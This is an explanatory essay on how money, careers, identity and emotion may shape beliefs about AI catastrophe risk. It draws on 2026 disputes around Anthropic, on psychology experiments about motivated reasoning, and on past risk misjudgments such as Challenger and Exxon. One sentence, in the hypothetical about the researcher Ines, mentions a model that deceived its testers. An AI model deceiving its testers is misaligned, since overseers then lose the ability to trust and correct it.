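# Motivated reasoning and incentives in beliefs about AI risk

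## What does it mean for an incentive to shape a belief about AI risk?

Researchers, company executives and commentators disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and much of the argument is about motives. People on each side accuse the other side of believing what is profitable, flattering or comforting. This is usually an accusation of motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion steers a person's reasoning, usually without the person noticing.

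The public dispute over AI risk intensified in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), and warned that the industry was gambling with everyone's lives. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Critics called such warnings marketing. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) described the extinction story as one the AI industry itself had imposed. Others thought the labs were still understating the danger. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's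 nonprofit, did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026).

In this dispute, "AI risk" means the dangers that Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* sorts into loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and misuse, where a person gets an AI system to help create something like a new virus. The article also includes catastrophes short of extinction, such as cyberattacks that bring down power grids or the financial system. Lost jobs and biased software are separate worries, though many critics think they deserve the attention instead. The risk lies mostly in the future. After his warning, Hubinger said he thinks present models pose little risk, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026). He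 worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising once AI systems can improve themselves.

The press often calls people who worry about AI catastrophe "doomers". More useful, neutral labels are "risk-concerned" for those who think AI catastrophe is likely enough to demand action and "risk-sceptical" for those who do not.

### Wanting to be right and wanting to believe

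The classic psychological account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. It distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal, such as those who expect to defend their judgment to others, tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal tend to use the ones most likely to deliver the conclusion they want.

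Even so, people cannot believe anything they like. Kunda argues that they search their memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, build a case that ought to persuade a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion only if the case holds together. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall her successes more readily than her failures. Because she does not notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories, she keeps what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier psychologists, called an "illusion of objectivity". The need for a plausible case probably constrains beliefs about AI catastrophe less than beliefs about exam marks, because nobody has observed a superintelligence and both an alarmed person and a dismissive one can build a plausible case.

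Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, distinguishes motivated reasoning from wishful thinking. In wishful thinking, a desire that something be true helps produce the belief, whereas in motivated reasoning the desire is to believe it. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everyone, so wishful thinking explains dismissal of the risk much more easily than alarm. Motivated reasoning can also explain alarm, because a person may want to believe that AI will kill everyone if the belief makes her job important or vindicates what she has been telling her friends for ten years.

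Worsnip also distinguishes two ways a belief can be convenient: its truth may suit the person who holds it, or it may be comfortable to hold. One of his examples is a billionaire who thinks that income tax is theft. If that is true, he never has to choose between justice and his own money. But one could object that he doesn't need it to be true, since his taxes will fall as long as enough other people believe it. The belief would then be convenient only because it is comfortable. He could lobby for lower taxes without believing that income tax is theft, but it is nicer to think that justice is on his side.

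A belief can also be comfortable because it removes a hard choice. Worsnip's example is an opponent of regulation who denies that climate change is a serious danger, and so never has to weigh the harms of regulation against those of climate change. A possible example from the AI industry is the argument, which Nolan attributes to executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, that safety and capability do not inherently conflict because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time (though the consequences can be worse when they don't). It would suit the companies if this were true, and believing it spares their staff an unpleasant trade-off. The belief may still be correct, and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of convenience should lower anyone's confidence in it.

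A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone asked for an honest judgment stands to gain or lose depending on what they conclude. It doesn't require any particular state of mind. A researcher who owns shares in her employer and must decide whether its new model is safe to release has a conflict of interest before she starts reasoning about the question, and she still has one even if her judgment is faultless.

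### Five routes from an incentive to a statement

The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) offers three possibilities about people who warn of AI risk: they are wrong, they are exaggerating for relevance or funding, or they are right. This list conflates whether a warning is true with why someone gives it. A warning can be true or false whether or not the person giving it has something to gain.

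The effect of a warning is also distinct from its cause. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), grants that the people who issue them are sincere. Both could be right about what the warnings do for the companies, but that wouldn't show why anyone issued them.

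Ines, a hypothetical researcher, works at a frontier lab and owns shares in it. She tells a journalist that AI could kill us all and that the safest course is for careful people like her colleagues to build it first. (Coxon attributed roughly this reasoning to Anthropic's staff.) Her statement is both alarming and self-serving, and she could have come to say this in at least five different ways.

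**The incentive changed her belief.** Ines arrived unsure whether anyone should build such systems. As her shares grew in value, she began to look up arguments about reckless rivals more often than arguments for stopping, and to judge the arguments about rivals less strictly. When a model deceived its testers, she took that as proof that the world needed careful labs, though it could equally have been evidence against building such systems at all. Worsnip lists these habits (gathering evidence selectively, weighing it unevenly, and misreading what it supports) as the ways motivated reasoning works. The telltale sign would be that her opinion changed after she acquired the stake, while people without a stake who saw the same evidence did not change their minds. A dated forecast from before she joined would help a lot in showing whether her opinion had changed.

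**The incentive selected her.** Perhaps Ines believed all this at university and applied to the lab because of it. Mint notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the mission of developing AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and attracted many employees who share it. This is a selection effect, in which a group holds a belief because people who already held it joined or stayed. The salary may have helped bring Ines to the lab without changing her mind. In this case, each employee's opinion would stay the same over the years of employment, and the average would change only when people joined or left.

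Selection also complicates an argument of Worsnip's. He takes a convenient belief as evidence of motivated reasoning because it would look like a coincidence if unbiased reasoning happened to reach the convenient answer, and a bigger one the more people show the same pattern. But selection could also explain why thousands of employees hold the view that suits their employer, even if none of them reasoned badly after they were hired.

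**The incentive steered what she reads and whom she meets.** Suppose Ines has no wish to believe either thing. Her job brings her internal reports of misbehaving models and daily gossip about rivals' lapses. In the past year she has not had lunch with anyone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy or anyone who would close her lab. She may reason well from this lopsided sample, and Worsnip points out that philosophers dispute whether a person in her position is irrational. Giving her the missing material would test whether the lopsided sample fully explains her view. If it does, her view should move, but if she wants the conclusion, she will probably find fault with whatever she is given. Steering what someone reads and whom they meet can also improve a belief, since someone inside a lab may see better evidence than anyone outside it.

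**The incentive changed only what she says.** Ines may privately think the danger is small but exaggerate it because a formidable product sells, or she may think it is far worse than she admits. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and voice fear in private. When social or professional pressure causes such a gap between public and private views, it is called preference falsification. Anonymous surveys could reveal it, and so could choices that require a sacrifice. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. He may well mean it, but saying so takes less sacrifice than doing it and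 therefore reveals less about his private belief.

**The incentive did nothing.** The evidence alone persuaded Ines, and it would have done so whatever her job. In that case, we would expect people with other stakes, or none, to reach a similar view after seeing the same evidence. We would also expect her to change her mind when the evidence changes, even when that costs her money. This history has a little real-world support. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or at 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. That is close to Hubinger's figure and comes from a much wider group than the staff of one company. I would not put much weight on the similarity, because Hubinger was talking about the next decade, the survey question had no such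 limit, and machine learning researchers have incentives of their own.

Suppose Ines's shares became worthless overnight and nothing else in her life changed. If the shares had affected only what she said, that could change within days. If they had distorted her belief, it might drift back over months, or it might persist because she would still have all the arguments she had built. If the lab had selected her for her views or influenced what she read, or if the evidence alone had persuaded her, little would change. Telling these last cases apart would require finding out what she thought before she was hired, or what outsiders conclude from the same files.

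Real cases rarely isolate the effect of an incentive. A resignation, for example, changes a person's pay, colleagues, reading and freedom to speak in the same week. Several explanations of how a person came to hold a belief can also be true at once.

It is hard to tell whether an incentive shaped a belief or something else did. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people may see more of the evidence. They may also have staked more of their lives on the technology mattering, have joined when hardly anyone but believers would, spend their days with other worried senior people, or feel freer to say what they think. All of these explanations fit Marks's observation, which was an impression of his colleagues rather than a count.

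### Which way the incentives push

The table below covers four groups. The AI safety field consists of the researchers and organisations whose main work is preventing AI catastrophe. "Public critics" are the columnists, academics and campaigners who challenge the industry's claims before a general audience. "Up" means towards a higher estimate of the risk or a louder warning, and "down" means the reverse. The entries are pressures one would expect from each group's position, not measured effects.

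| Group | Money | Career | Identity | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Up: fearsome technology attracts investors. Down: alarm may bring a halt or strict rules | Up: safety teams grow with the danger. Down: warnings delay launches | Up: "we are the careful ones" needs a real danger. Down: it also needs a danger they can manage | Up: dread at test results. Down: guilt about building |
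| AI safety field | Up: donors pay for work on a grave problem. Down: labs offer well-paid jobs | Up: reputations rest on past warnings. Down: officials prefer moderate advisers | Up: pride in having seen it early. Down: pride in doubting one's own side | Up: fear, sense of purpose. Down: longing for a normal future |
| Machine learning researchers | Up: grants for safety research. Down: industry pay and funding | Up: safety is a growing topic. Down: rules may restrict their research | Up: theirs is the field that matters most. Down: scorn for science fiction | Up: regret about past work. Down: affection for it |
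| Public critics | Up: alarm sells. Down: so does debunking | Up: a warning that comes true makes a name. Down: extinction talk crowds out their own subject | Up: companies are reckless. Down: companies are hype merchants | Up: anger at being put in danger. Down: anger at being manipulated |

Lab staff have the largest sums at stake. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. According to estimates cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), nearly all of them became millionaires on paper. They would lose money if public alarm halted development, but would gain if investors concluded that the technology is powerful enough to be frightening. *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype but Fails* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company's co-founders have pledged to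 give away 80 percent of their personal equity. The pledge reduces their private gain, but the size of the gift still depends on the share price.

In the AI safety field, financial incentives mostly push estimates of risk upward, but people in the field have the same reason as everyone else to hope they are wrong. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, warned in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. If he turned out to be mistaken, he would presumably be delighted, even though his employer would lose much of its purpose.

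Distrust of AI companies can push public critics either to believe or to dismiss warnings of extinction, so it isn't enough to predict a critic's view. Seymour distrusts the companies and concludes that their talk of extinction is hype that distracts from damage already under way. In the week of the stock-market launch, Hindustan Times reports, an open letter denounced Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" amid a backlash from safety advocates who think the company has abandoned its commitments. These advocates also distrust the company, but they believe the danger is real.

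## How good is the evidence that people believe what suits them?

Showing that pressures on people who talk about AI risk change what they believe is much harder than listing those pressures. Psychologists have tested whether such pressures change beliefs for decades, mostly with subjects who had no connection to AI. The best of these experiments show that assigning people a side in a dispute shifts their private judgment towards that side. The evidence on political bias is weaker, and one of the best-known findings in that area has not held up.

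### How a wish gets into the reasoning

Early researchers assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics replied that every experiment offered as proof could be explained without such a wish. For example, a student who blames a bad exam result on unfair questions may be protecting her pride, but if she has done well in every other exam, unfair questions may also be the more likely explanation. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had neglected to ask how a motive would affect what people believe.

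Kunda argued that people's wishes affect the case they build for a conclusion. Wishes can influence which facts and rules come to mind, and how long people go on thinking. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski emphasised the last effect. In his model, people go through much the same sequence of thoughts whatever they want to believe, but stop at different points. Kunda thought that wishes could also change the sequence from the start.

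In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people's hopes affect how long they wait before accepting a result. They told subjects they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Subjects who hoped for green waited longer before accepting the result than those who hoped the strip would not change. This account comes from the psychologist Dan Gilbert, in a passage reproduced in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

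The subjects weren't serving a client or arguing a case, so this is a fairly clean test of whether wishes affect beliefs. A critic from the 1970s could still have replied that people who feel well have good reason to think they don't have a dangerous deficiency. If the strip indicates that they do, it may well be slow or faulty, so a sensible person with no preference would also wait a bit longer.

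### Giving people a side

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by assigning the motive at random. If a coin flip determines who gains from which answer, the two groups will start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference must come from the incentive or something that came with it.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people believe what suits them, using material from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued the driver of a car for $100,000. Pairs of subjects, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same material, and a close guess earned a small bonus. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports that plaintiffs guessed about $18,500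 more than defendants when subjects learned their roles before reading, and about $6,900 more when they learned them afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles before reading failed to settle in 28 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the other pairs.

Both groups had the same stake when they guessed, so if wishful thinking had affected only the guess itself, the gap would have been the same in both. Most of the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. Kunda reports that timing also matters for the wish to be right. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard this before they saw the evidence. If the pattern carries over to AI, it matters whether a researcher studied the arguments about catastrophe before or after she took a job at a lab.

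Auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit usually pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people with conflicting interests stated in public with what they judged in private. Affiliation with an interested party easily swayed participants' judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private judgments agreed, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments. If the conflict had affected only what they were willing to say, their private judgments should have been unaffected. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the phrase "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how much such conflicts have compromised them.

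In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions, where sides are assigned at random. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its case. Neither an hour of argument with the other side nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed these effects, though they were smaller than those in earlier laboratory studies.

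None of these role experiments quite separates the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of working to defend it. A debater spends her preparation time thinking up arguments for one side, and she might well move towards it even if she didn't care who won. A plaintiff who combs the file for useful testimony also ends up with a lopsided set of facts. So the experiments show that a role can change a belief, but not how much each effect contributes. Because a job at an AI company can involve both, the difference may matter mostly when someone tries to correct the bias.

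### When prior beliefs give the same result

Much of the research on motivated reasoning is about politics, where experimenters can't assign people their convictions. In the best-known example, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. In one version, the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of users got better, compared with 84 percent of the others, but the 223 recoveries make the cream look effective.

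Other subjects saw the same numbers presented as the effects of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on the gun question their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not. This result was alarming because it suggested that clever people are better at fooling themselves.

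Later tests have not supported the claim that numerical ability strengthens politically motivated reasoning. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, meaning they committed to an analysis plan before collecting the data, and did not find clear support for the effect. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The simpler claim, that people read a table more accurately when the answer agrees with what they already think, has stronger support.

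Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, found that pattern in opinions about AI. They showed 1,692 German adults a table of applicants' satisfaction with two procedures for handling parking permit applications. One procedure had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 202 and 41, so the second did better (83 percent satisfied against 78). For some subjects, the procedures were labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Others were told that specialised clerks handled the applications in one procedure and an AI system did so in the other, and the experimenters varied which had the better numbers.

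With the neutral labels, people's feelings about AI made no difference to their answers. With the AI labels, those whose feelings agreed most strongly with the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the neutral group, and those whose feelings clashed with it most strongly were more than 20 points less likely. In a second study, with 2,464 people, the effect was similarly strong for safety tests of self-driving cars. For forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend, people were less accurate when the correct answer was unwelcome, but no more accurate when it was welcome. Opinions about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had a much less consistent effect than feelings about the technology.

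These figures describe people at the extremes of the scale, so the effect on someone with mild feelings would be smaller. The analysis also pools people who like AI with people who dislike it, so it doesn't show whether one group is more biased than the other.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raised a modern version of the 1970s objection against the political studies. People who differ in their politics also differ in what they already believe, and even someone with no preferred conclusion should judge new evidence in light of their existing beliefs. Jettinghoff (2025) makes the general point in *Believe What You Will* that it can be reasonable to look harder at a claim that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence.

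A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose Ana and Ben read a report that concludes an AI system is dangerous. Both think the report is equally likely to be sound, in which case its conclusion is certainly right, or worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. Before reading it, Ana thought the system was 90 percent likely to be dangerous, and Ben thought it was 10 percent likely.

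If the system is dangerous, the probability of getting this report is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the system is safe, the probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning the report is three times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, both readers must therefore multiply their odds of danger by 3. Ana's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96 percent, and Ben's rise from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25 percent.

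They should also revise their opinions of the report. The probability that it is sound is now (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 64 percent, for Ana. For Ben, with 0.1 in place of 0.9, it is about 17 percent. Neither has a preference about the conclusion, but to an onlooker Ana seems to praise the report because she likes what it concludes, and Ben seems to dismiss it because he doesn't. The same reasoning could explain at least part of Lord, Ross and Lepper's finding that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought better of the study that agreed with them. However, Ben does move towards the report's conclusion, which someone who was simply protecting a belief might not do.

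This objection may apply to the table experiments too. What a person already believes can't change the arithmetic, but many people can't do the arithmetic. In the parking permit study, subjects chose correctly only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing may reasonably choose the answer she already thought more likely. Hemesath and Tepe accept a related point, that respondents may treat the table as evidence from a source they only partly trust.

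Bayesian updating and motivated reasoning can also operate together. Hemesath and Tepe describe a model by the political scientist Andrew Little in which people update as Bayesians but sometimes completely reject a signal that would make their beliefs less pleasant. Hemesath and Tepe suggest testing the model by varying who supposedly produced the numbers, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

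The experiments with assigned roles avoid the objection. Before the experimenters assigned roles in the motorcycle case, the plaintiffs had no more reason than the defendants to expect a generous judge, so differences in their prior beliefs cannot explain the gap.

Jettinghoff tried a different reply in four studies. He found that people look for flaws in good evidence against their preferred beliefs, and that they also count weak material, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it supports those beliefs. Extra caution about surprising claims would not explain why people accept the weak material. A firm prior belief still might, because someone who is nearly sure of a conclusion has some reason to trust an anecdote that fits it.

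His later studies fit poorly with the idea that people must hide their bias from themselves. Many of his participants approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. But in the last two experiments, even people who said they valued unbiased reasoning counted anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral motive to do so. Most people who argue about AI catastrophe think the answer matters greatly for moral reasons, so a commitment to following the evidence may protect them from bias less than they think.

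### Does expertise protect?

Many of these subjects were amateurs doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or so, but lawyers apparently do no better, at least when they represent a client. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 American law students to act for the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case, note that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among lawyers as well as students. Kahan says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that wishes can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that researchers have sometimes found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they wanted its conclusion to be true.

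*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a classic study in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher marks to the version that was more favorable to the activists. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. The experts in these experiments were clearly not judging the methods alone, but a reviewer who has reason to expect a certain result may, like Ana, reasonably take that result as a sign that the study worked.

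Borjas and Breznau reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and tested the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had said beforehand whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

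Borjas and Breznau found that, after adjusting for teams' disciplines, size and experience, teams in favour of immigration tended to get more positive results than teams against it. The gap was equal to the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates. Combinations of five modelling choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, including whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration each year. Other participants rated the models from descriptions that left out the results, and on average they gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams.

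This result is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. Only nine teams were classed as opposed to immigration, and the groups' average results were similar before the adjustments. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the effect depends on a coding error that in effect removed 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the hypothesis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) explains that each of those teams ended up alone in its category of academic discipline. When a model adjusts for each category separately, the adjustment absorbs whatever is distinctive about a lone team, so that team can no longer affect the estimate for ideology. With the coding changed, the effect was not statistically significant, and it was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of the 84 models that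 Auspurg and Brüderl tried.

Borjas and Breznau reject this in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), where they call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions, while repeating that the sample was small. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, mocks their reply for marking results as significant at a threshold of 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05. The same post allows that a weak estimate can still be evidence of an effect's direction if nobody selected it for its result, but the critics suspect roughly that kind of selection.

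For now, the study is weak evidence either way. The effect depends on how one classifies four teams, so it is too fragile to show that ideology distorts research. But failing to find the effect doesn't show that researchers are unaffected by ideology, especially as they had little to gain here and were not publishing their analyses separately. It also isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would have wanted. A reader commenting on the blog summary points out that some libertarians favour immigration because it might weaken support for welfare programmes.

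Expertise therefore does not reliably protect people against this kind of bias. Because the numeracy result is in doubt, there is also little reason to think that skill makes people more biased.

### From the laboratory to a career

The size of these effects is hard to apply to beliefs about AI risk. The $18,500 gap in the motorcycle case was nearly a fifth of the sum in dispute, which is a large effect for about an hour of playing the role of a plaintiff or defendant. But participants were guessing an award that could have fallen almost anywhere in a wide range. No formula converts that gap into a correction for someone's estimate of the probability of extinction, so it would be a mistake to reduce Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent by a fifth.

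People have a stronger wish to believe what suits them when a fortune is at stake than when a small bonus is. Their bias isn't necessarily stronger in proportion, because being wrong would also harm them more. An engineer with millions of dollars in AI company shares could be killed by a risk they had dismissed. Increasing the debaters' reward for accuracy tenfold didn't remove their bias, but the larger reward was still small.

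Bias could also grow or shrink over time. An experimental subject plays a role for an afternoon, while an employee may spend ten years among colleagues who share her interests, and a slight bias in what she notices each week could add up. But long experience with a topic exposes people to facts they can't explain away. Lawyers eventually find out what judges award and can adjust their expectations. People who forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe get much weaker feedback, so a biased estimate is less likely to be corrected.

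Some evidence comes from real disputes over money. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards. Each side tended to compare its district with others that made its demands look reasonable, and talks broke down more often when the comparisons were self-serving. The negotiators were experienced and had a good deal at stake. But they may have chosen their comparisons as a bargaining tactic, and someone who becomes a union leader probably thought that teachers deserved more money before she got the job.

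The same problem affects nearly all evidence from outside the laboratory. Experimenters can randomly assign only small stakes, and people acquire large ones through careers they have chosen. Nobody has given ten million dollars of Anthropic shares to a random half of a group of undecided researchers and asked the whole group about extinction five years later. Even that experiment would show only an average effect, not whether the shares had changed any particular researcher's mind.

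## Did experts with a stake in the answer misjudge risks in the past?

As in the debate about AI risk, people's stakes in past disputes about risk were not randomly assigned, but we now know who was right in some of those disputes. In a few, the records are also detailed enough for us to tell people who misjudged a danger from people who judged it correctly but said something else.

### Seeing too little danger

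In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The managers were responsible for the launch schedule and the budget, and a higher risk would have threatened both.

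NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing at least two in 135 flights was about 39 percent based on the engineers' figure and about one in a million based on the managers'.

Hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic, since Feynman interviewed some of them after the accident. But the officer responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought careful inspection might bring the failure rate of a mature rocket below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000.

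Engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The estimates became more pessimistic with distance from the manufacturer and from NASA's management, as one would expect if incentives mattered, but four estimates are too few to establish a pattern. The independent engineer may not have been the most accurate, since the main engines never destroyed a shuttle. That record fits the Marshall estimate better than his, although NASA improved the engines over the years.

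Feynman's account of how the standards slipped is more informative than the estimates. Engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the O-rings on some flights, though the design allowed for no erosion. In the worst case they considered, the erosion was a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

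Officials responded similarly to cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The original rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. Officials later set the limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. They also argued that a cracked blade shouldn't count as a failure unless it broke. Officials had an argument for each step, much as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict, and each step allowed the next flight to go ahead.

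It is unclear whether the managers believed their own figure. Feynman thought they might have used it to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Their arguments about the O-rings look more like self-deception, because they made those arguments to each other as well as to outsiders.

People's private spending can help to separate these possibilities. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them, a business called securitisation. Many people later suspected that the bankers knew house prices would collapse but kept selling for their bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking up the bankers' own homes, since anyone who foresaw the crash had a strong reason to sell, or at least not to buy. They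 compared 400 mid-level managers and traders in securitisation, mostly from the guest list of an industry conference in early 2006, with 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts who worked outside housing.

In 2005 the securitisation staff bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Between 2000 and 2010 their housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' after adjustment for age. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Larger bonuses may explain some of the purchases, but once the boom ended, the staff were also unusually quick to sell the homes they had bought during it, which suggests they had expected the good years to last.

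So most of these people probably weren't lying about the housing market in general. It is harder to say what misled them. Those who worked for sellers of the bonds did worse with their homes than those who worked for buyers, and sellers had more to gain from optimism. But optimists may have been more likely to take jobs selling mortgage bonds, and pessimists may have left before the 2006 conference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't show why the staff were unaware of the bubble, and that even a rational person with the same information might have missed it. They also couldn't see whether any of the staff had bet against housing in other ways, or what the staff thought of the riskiest loans, which were not the kind the staff took out themselves.

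### Knowing better than the company's public statements

Scientists at the oil company Exxon seem to have judged the danger of global warming correctly even though their employer had a great deal to lose. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Of the 16 they found, 12 came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections agreed with the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in projections by academic and government scientists.

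Meanwhile the company's leaders told the public that nobody could make such projections reliably. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An internal projection from 1982 had implied a difference of 1.3°C.

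Exxon's salaries evidently didn't corrupt its scientists' projections. It is less clear whether the executives shared the scientists' beliefs. A company scientist had briefed Exxon's management committee on global warming in 1977, and a 1988 memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in public, which sounds like a communications strategy. Even so, Raymond might have persuaded himself that his scientists were wrong. The documents prove that the company had the knowledge, but they don't prove that every executive who spoke for it believed the scientists' findings.

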